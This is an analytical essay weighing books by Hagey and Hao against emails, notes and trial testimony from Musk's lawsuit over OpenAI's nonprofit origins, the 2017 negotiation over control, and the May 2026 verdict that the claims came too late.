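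Hagey also gives a more ordinary explanation for OpenAI's nonprofit form. When Altman ran Y Combinator, he set up a nonprofit arm for long-term projects, including a study of universal basic income, and OpenAI grew out of it. Hagey thinks Altman sees a nonprofit as somewhere to work out ideas and let "pet projects grow". On this account, he was already using the form for research that no investor would fund, so he didn't devise it to win over Musk or the researchers. But he may not have expected every project to remain a nonprofit once it had grown, because projects usually leave an incubator as they develop.

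Two investors who knew Altman well also doubted that he chose the nonprofit form purely on principle, according to Pedro Doria's wiki. Michael Moritz of the venture capital firm Sequoia thought a nonprofit did not suit Altman's nature. Paul Graham, a co-founder of Y Combinator, later suggested that the choice was partly a practical necessity, because Altman was still running Y Combinator at the time.

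Graham's suggestion would explain why Altman went ahead with a nonprofit after Musk proposed an ordinary company. It also fits the dates, since Altman left Y Combinator in 2019, the same year OpenAI took on investors. But a founder who believed in the nonprofit form would also have rejected Musk's proposal, and OpenAI's need for computing power is enough to explain the timing.

Graham isn't a neutral witness either. In May 2026 the technology blogger John Gruber asked whether Y Combinator owns a stake in OpenAI, which could be worth billions at OpenAI's valuation. Gruber (2026) also noticed that Graham kept denying that Y Combinator had removed Altman, but that Graham did not say Altman was honest.

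Hagey gives a less friendly account of Altman's departure from Y Combinator. When Keen asked her whether Graham had thrown him out, she answered "Yes, a little bit", and described a general mutiny over his side projects. Altman had become obsessed with OpenAI and stopped paying attention to his job. Jessica Livingston, another Y Combinator co-founder, was so hurt to learn how much time he was spending on OpenAI that she reportedly did not speak to him for years. Some partners also objected that he used Y Combinator shares to attract staff to OpenAI. They saw a possible conflict of interest or, in Hagey's words quoted by The Economist, "an unseemly leveraging of the YC brand".

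Altman's neglect of Y Combinator reflects badly on him as a colleague. It is also some evidence that he believed in OpenAI, because he risked his position and several friendships for a project in which he held no shares, though ambition would explain this equally well.

### An unstable structure

Hagey is more certain that OpenAI's structure could not work than she is about anyone's motives. From 2019 a nonprofit board had the legal power to dismiss the chief executive and overrule the business. But the business needed billions from investors, who had no say on the board and invested largely because of Altman. The board therefore could not use its main power, firing Altman, without threatening the funding on which everything else depended.

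In November 2023 the nonprofit's board fired Altman. Microsoft, the largest investor, could do little except plead with the directors and offer Altman a job. More than 700 employees threatened to leave, and Altman was back within days. Hagey told Keen On America that the conflict "nearly destroyed the company" and that the contradictions behind it remained. She expected that keeping the nonprofit in control, as OpenAI had decided to do, would make fundraising much harder because investors like to have some say over their money. OpenAI's later change to a public benefit corporation removed the cap on returns but left the nonprofit in control.

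This claim is about how the structure works, and it would be true even if the founders had been entirely sincere. People often design institutions in good faith that cannot survive success. If the founders did not foresee in 2015 how much money AGI would take, they had no reason to expect a conflict with investors they did not yet have. The instability would be evidence against their sincerity only if they had known the nonprofit would have to give way and had asked for donations anyway.

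### What later conduct can prove

In the legal scholar Tim Wu's reading, Altman "outfoxed his patron". That fairly describes the outcome, since Musk supplied much of the early money and Altman ended up with the organisation. But it can also suggest that Altman intended this from the start, and Hagey offers little evidence for that. Musk was not an unwitting patron either, since he knew about the unusual pay arrangements, had questioned the legal structure, and was to have a seat on the board.

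Other reviewers think Hagey is too easy on Altman. Hashim complains that she sometimes gives him the last word, but this mainly concerns events of 2024, not the founding. The Economist argues more broadly that she "explains away" some of his behaviour as dislike of conflict and Silicon Valley's habit of moving fast. Hagey did press him on how a for-profit OpenAI had seemingly helped to start the arms race it was meant to prevent, but he mostly equivocated.

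Hagey has said that people with a salesman's skills typically provoke the kind of distrust Altman does. In *Ronan Farrow on Sam Altman’s ‘unconstrained’ relationship with the truth*, Farrow praised both Hagey's and Hao's work but took a harsher view of Altman, calling him "an extraordinary case" even in an industry that relies on hype and expects founders to tell different groups different things. Farrow's point is stronger, because investors and executives deal with salesmen all the time and would have no reason to single out Altman if every good salesman attracted complaints like these.

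But even if Farrow is right about Altman's honesty, Altman's later conduct can't easily establish what he wanted in 2015. If he had planned from the start to turn OpenAI into a business under his control, he would have welcomed investors in 2019 and resisted the directors who tried to remove him in 2023. He would have done much the same if he had meant every word in 2015, changed his mind when he saw the cost of computing, and come to enjoy running the company.

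According to Keen On America, Hagey reported that Altman personally owned OpenAI's start-up fund while publicly claiming to have no equity in OpenAI. That later dishonesty is a good reason to give little weight to his own account of why he founded OpenAI, but it doesn't show that he meant to deceive Musk in 2015. Showing that would require evidence from that period, such as a private message about a future conversion, or a later act that makes sense only as part of an earlier plan. Hagey's account of how Altman won the struggle with Musk includes neither.

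## What the founders' emails, notes and testimony show

Apart from a suggestion by Musk in November 2015, the private messages in the court record about turning OpenAI into a profit-making company start in 2017. Musk sued Altman, Brockman and OpenAI in August 2024. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers quoted Brockman's private notes in the January 2026 ruling that sent the case to trial (FindLaw, *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*). At that stage the law required her to read the evidence in Musk's favour.

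In December 2024 OpenAI published a timeline of the dispute, with a selection of redacted emails that favours OpenAI and headings that support its case. The emails are more reliable than the headings. According to one heading, Musk said in January 2018 that OpenAI would certainly fail unless it merged into Tesla. In the email, he proposed a major expansion of OpenAI, Tesla's AI work, or both, and did not mention a merger.

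### Whether the nonprofit form was meant to last

Hao argues that the founders chose the nonprofit form to attract researchers and dropped it when it got in their way. Hagey thinks the structure was unstable, and she once suggested that the founders had both altruistic and financial motives from the beginning.

The 2015 documents state OpenAI's purpose clearly but contain little about how long it should keep its legal form. According to the order on FindLaw, the founders agreed that OpenAI would not exist for anyone's private gain and would seek to open-source its technology for the public benefit. None of the passages the judge quoted rules out a profit-making subsidiary. OpenAI's lawyers told the court that nobody had promised to keep it a nonprofit forever.

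Three weeks before the launch, Musk suggested an ordinary company with a parallel nonprofit, which shows that he did not then think a pure nonprofit essential. *Elon Musk tells his side of OpenAI's beginnings in trial* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that when OpenAI's lead lawyer, William Savitt, questioned him about his emails from that time, Musk complained that the questions were designed to trick him. But the founders did not adopt his suggestion, and he then donated to a nonprofit, so his email can't establish what he believed he was paying for.

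By July 2017 the founders were treating the nonprofit as an early stage. On 13 July Brockman texted Shivon Zilis, who worked for Musk and acted as his liaison with OpenAI, that Musk had just told him a nonprofit was definitely right early on but might not be right now. Brockman added that he and Sutskever agreed. The text is good evidence because Brockman wrote it the same day, years before the lawsuit, to someone who could easily have checked it with Musk.

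Eight days later Brockman sent Musk a plan in three stages: a research nonprofit until the end of 2017, a for-profit company for AI research and hardware from 2018, and eventually a government project. He put question marks beside the date of the last stage, but including it at all suggests that the aim was not simply to get rich.

These messages support Hao's claim that the founders gave up the nonprofit form when it became inconvenient, but not the idea that they had planned to do so from the start, or Hagey's suggestion that they were already seeking large profits in 2015.

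Hao's explanation of why the nonprofit form was useful has stronger support in documents from 2017 and 2018 than in those from the founding. In notes of a September 2017 call, which OpenAI published, Musk said that when they changed the structure they must not "lose moral high ground". In January 2018 Brockman told him that the moral high ground was their "biggest tool", and that to keep it they should try their best to remain a nonprofit. Both men treated OpenAI's good reputation as an asset. But in the same email Brockman wrote that their duty should be to humanity, that they should work harder on safety, and that it doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies. He seems to have believed in the moral case and also found it useful.

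Musk testified before the trial that he had donated to OpenAI on the terms that it be open source and stay a nonprofit. In an earlier ruling, the judge had called it "a toss-up" whether a charitable trust existed at all, according to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*. In January 2026 she found that the evidence about Musk's terms was genuinely in dispute.

### Profit, control and the negotiation of 2017

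In Hagey's account, Musk tried to take over OpenAI and Altman beat him by winning over the others. In Hao's account, both men wanted to be in charge. The 2017 emails support much of each account.

The negotiation began with computing costs. In June 2017 Sutskever told Musk that OpenAI needed ten times as many graphics processors, the chips used to train AI, within a month or two. In July he estimated that AGI would take less than $10 billion of hardware. His immediate request was for 5,000 processors instead of 600, which would cost about $12 million to buy and $5–6 million to run over the next year.

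The billions were a forecast, since in November Brockman put OpenAI's needs for 2018 at $150 million at most and noted that more money would not make them move faster at that point. OpenAI's later account, in which it had no choice, overstates how immediate the pressure was. But Musk shared the forecast. O'Brien (2026), in *Could anything but profit steer AI?*, observed that Musk and Altman agreed on at least one thing at the trial, that building AI would take enormous amounts of money.

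Musk also wanted to change the structure. On 21 July he forwarded an article about China's AI plans and called them "maybe another reason to change course". On 11 August OpenAI's program beat leading professionals at a one-on-one version of the video game Dota 2, and he told the others that this was "the triggering event" for the next step.

The founders then spent about six weeks discussing terms. On 4 September Zilis told Brockman that Musk sounded "fairly non-negotiable" about owning 50% to 60% of the company. Altman testified that Musk had at one point asked for 90%, according to World Auto Forum's *OpenAI chief Sam Altman denies betraying Elon Musk*. Musk also wanted to be chief executive. According to OpenAI, he said he needed $80 billion to build a city on Mars. Altman told the court that Musk said something like "maybe I should pass it to my children" when they discussed who would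 succeed him (Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*).

Musk repeatedly answered on the stand that his control would have been temporary. Ortutay reported that Musk said he had wanted a majority stake and four of seven board seats at first, but that new shareholders would have diluted both. Musk compared this to Tesla, where he once had a majority and now owns around 15%.

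An email Musk sent on 13 September 2017 partly supports him. He wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company, but this will change quickly". He expected the board to grow to 12 or perhaps 16 people. On a board of 16, his four seats would give him a quarter of the votes, the least he said he would be comfortable with.

But the same email required all but one of the existing directors to approve any new director. If Musk had filled his four seats on a board of seven, his appointees could have blocked the new directors who were supposed to dilute his control. Any two of the other founders could also have blocked new directors, but they would have had no majority to protect. Musk may have expected to give up control, but his terms would have let him keep it. Altman testified that he didn't believe the control would be temporary, as The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported,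 and that he thought no one person should control AGI.

On 15 September Musk had his wealth manager, Jared Birchall, register a public benefit corporation called Open Artificial Intelligence Technologies, Inc. This makes it hard to argue that Musk objected to a for-profit company in principle. The judge wrote that he had insisted throughout that OpenAI remain a "philanthropic endeavor", but in the longer notes of the September call he asked how to move from a nonprofit to something "essentially philanthropic" that would be a "B-corp or C-corp or something". The founders used "B-corp" to mean a public benefit corporation. Musk also wanted to keep the nonprofit "in some form".

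Sutskever and Brockman nearly accepted Musk's terms, but on 20 September they sent him and Altman an email titled "Honest Thoughts". They told Musk that his terms could give him "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". They also reminded him that he had said he needed to be chief executive so that everyone would know who was in charge, even though he hated the job. They wrote that OpenAI existed to avoid an "AGI dictatorship", so it made no sense to create a structure in which he could become a dictator if he chose.

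They also did not understand why the title of chief executive mattered so much to Altman, since his reasons kept changing. They asked him, "Is AGI truly your primary motivation?" and how it connected to his political goals. When Musk's lead lawyer, Steven Molo, asked Altman at trial what those goals were, Altman said he had been thinking of running for governor of California.

The email is among the best evidence of what Musk and Altman wanted, because Sutskever and Brockman wrote it while they still hoped to work with both men and before anyone was preparing for a trial. It strengthens the claim in both books that Altman wanted power, but gives mixed support to Hagey's explanation of how he won. Sutskever and Brockman praised Altman for standing his ground when they were ready to ignore the question of who would control AGI, which suggests that he influenced them. But they also gave their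 own reasons for refusing Musk and told Altman that they couldn't fully trust his judgement, so they were not simply following him.

Musk replied nine minutes later. He wrote that the others could do something on their own or continue OpenAI as a nonprofit, and that he would stop funding it until they firmly committed to staying. Otherwise, he wrote, he would be a fool "providing free funding for you to create a startup". He later proposed that OpenAI attach itself to Tesla "as its cash cow". Altman testified that he resisted because Tesla had to sell cars and OpenAI could not have ensured that anyone there acted on its mission. Musk left in February 2018, saying he would pursue AI at Tesla.

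Musk's reply makes sense as the complaint of a donor who felt used. Someone can reasonably be willing to invest in a company he runs but not to donate to one that will enrich other people. But this objection is narrower than his public one, that OpenAI had to remain a charity for humanity's sake. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reports that he also testified that he had no problem with the 2019 and 2021 investments because OpenAI capped the returns, though he would have objected if the caps had been too high. When Savitt asked why he had never formed a nonprofit to pursue AGI, he answered, "I did. I created OpenAI."

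The negotiation supports Hao's view that Musk wanted to lead, and his demands in 2017 were far larger than anything in the 2015 emails. It doesn't establish why, since he still feared that Google would win.

### Brockman's notes and the assurances to Musk

After Musk's angry reply, Altman wrote that he remained "enthusiastic about the non-profit structure!" Brockman told Musk through Zilis that he would like to continue with it too. Musk's lawyer Marc Toberoff later called such statements "knowingly false assurances" (Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk*). Both books portray Altman as someone who tells people what they want to hear.

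In September 2017 Brockman wrote that this was their only chance "to get out from Elon", and asked himself, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" He thought accepting Musk's terms would destroy their ability to choose and "the economics". On 6 November he wrote that he and Sutskever had concluded over breakfast that "we truly want the b-corp".

Altman seems less set on a conversion in the same notes. He said that he cared most about Brockman and Sutskever being motivated, and that if they weren't going to be happy with the nonprofit, they should work out the B-corp. He also preferred to keep Musk involved. Brockman's notes are the only record of this. Taken at face value, though, the strongest private evidence that a founder wanted to convert OpenAI and make money from it concerns Brockman, who gets much less attention than Altman in either book.

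In the most quoted passage of the notes, Brockman wrote that they could not say they were committed to the nonprofit, because "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie". According to Fortune (2026), which called the notes the most damaging single piece of evidence, Brockman wrote this after a meeting at which he and Altman had assured Musk that OpenAI would stay a nonprofit.

The longer extract that OpenAI published suggests a different order. The sentence comes before Brockman's account of the meeting, and he then immediately drafts what they should say instead, which is that they had concerns and wanted to see how fundraising went. On this reading, he was deciding not to make a promise he might break. OpenAI adds that "committed" referred to specific demands. Musk wanted two more board seats, a promise from Brockman and Sutskever not to quit for some time, and an agreement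 not to poach staff. OpenAI says they never accepted these terms and never told him they had.

This plausibly explains the sentence about lying, but not everything else Brockman wrote. He admitted that "the true answer is that we want him out". He also expected that, if they converted, Musk's story would "correctly be that we weren't honest with him in the end", because they still wanted the for-profit company, just without him. OpenAI says Musk and his staff knew about this preference, but Brockman apparently thought Musk would still have good reason to feel deceived.

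According to Brockman's notes, they told Musk that they wanted to get more results in the nonprofit and raise money there. They did later raise money for it, so the statement was not simply false, but they didn't tell him what they would have preferred to do. Altman's enthusiasm in September is harder to judge. He was describing an attitude rather than making a promise, and he testified that none of the founders had promised Musk that they would rule out a for-profit subsidiary.

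After the meeting Brockman wrote that it would be wrong "to steal the non-profit" from Musk by converting it without him, and called this "pretty morally bankrupt". Days later he wrote that "it would be nice to be making the billions" and that they had been thinking of switching to a for-profit. OpenAI's reply of January 2026 didn't reproduce that later entry. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s Lawyer Pushes OpenAI’s Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion* (2026) reported that at the trial Brockman disclosed a stake worth almost $30 billion, and that Musk's lawyer, Molo, asked why he had not given most of it to the nonprofit.

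Brockman wanted to be rich in 2017, and he was partly open about it. In "Honest Thoughts", he and Sutskever admitted to Musk that the idea of a financial return two or three years away had driven their decisions, and called this a mistake. None of this evidence dates from 2015, when OpenAI was founded.

What Altman told Musk after Musk left the board is also in dispute. In March 2018 Altman told Microsoft about plans for a commercial venture. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, wondered whether OpenAI's big donors knew. He couldn't imagine that they had paid to gather talent so that OpenAI could "build a closed, for profit thing on its back". Altman sent Musk the proposed terms of the capped-profit company that August and a draft announcement in March 2019. Musk didn't reply to either message, but after the announcement he asked Altman to make clear that Musk had no financial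 interest in the company.

So Altman did tell Musk that the company would exist. But the draft described investors who "should never expect a profit", while an OpenAI witness later put the profit cap at "north of $250 billion". The judge found no evidence that Altman had given Musk the details of the cap or told him that OpenAI had moved substantially all its assets out of the nonprofit. This evidence fits Hao's and Hagey's picture of Altman as someone who chooses what each person hears. It is less relevant to why Musk first funded OpenAI, because most of his money arrived before the assurances of late 2017. Musk gave just under $10 million after leaving the board, all of it for office space.

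Molo told Altman that Sutskever, former chief technology officer Mira Murati, and former directors Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley had all testified that he lied to, misled or deceived them. Altman disagreed with them. Their testimony strengthens Hao's account of Altman's later conduct, but of the four, only Sutskever took part in the 2017 negotiation. By Brockman's account, Sutskever was also one of the two people who truly wanted the B-corp.

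### The verdict of 18 May 2026

The trial covered two claims, breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, which means unfairly keeping a benefit at someone else's expense (Fortune (2026)). It no longer included the fraud claim that the judge had allowed to proceed in January, which would have most directly raised the question of whether Altman and Brockman knowingly misled Musk. The judge also excluded the wider argument about AI's dangers, telling the lawyers, "This is not a trial on the safety of AI". The trial therefore added little about whether the founders believed in the mission, and it barely affects Hagey's evidence of Altman's early interest in AI or Hao's doubts about the idea of AGI.

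The nine jurors took about two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was advisory, but the judge accepted it the same day, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The Free Press Journal explained that the statute of limitations allowed three years for the charitable trust claim and two for unjust enrichment. Musk sued in August 2024, so his claims were too late if he knew, or should have known, what had happened by August 2021 for the first claim and August 2022 for the second.

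Musk said that he had lost confidence in his co-founders in stages and concluded only in late 2022 that they were betraying their promise. This was difficult to argue because he had posted in September 2020 that OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft". He told the court that he had meant it, but that Altman had then reassured him.

The Decoder (2026) reported that the jurors answered only the questions about timing on the verdict form and never reached the allegations. Some accounts of the trial wrongly report that the jury found that nobody deceived Musk. The verdict does count against his claim that OpenAI hid its plans from him until it was too late to sue. But Musk could have had enough warning to sue in time and still have been right that a promise was broken.

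Musk called the outcome a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Shubha Ghosh, a law professor at Syracuse University, thought such rulings can be appealed only in very rare circumstances, because the deadline is usually a clear rule (Syracuse University College of Law's *He Took Too Long*). No court appears to have ruled on an appeal by early December 2026.
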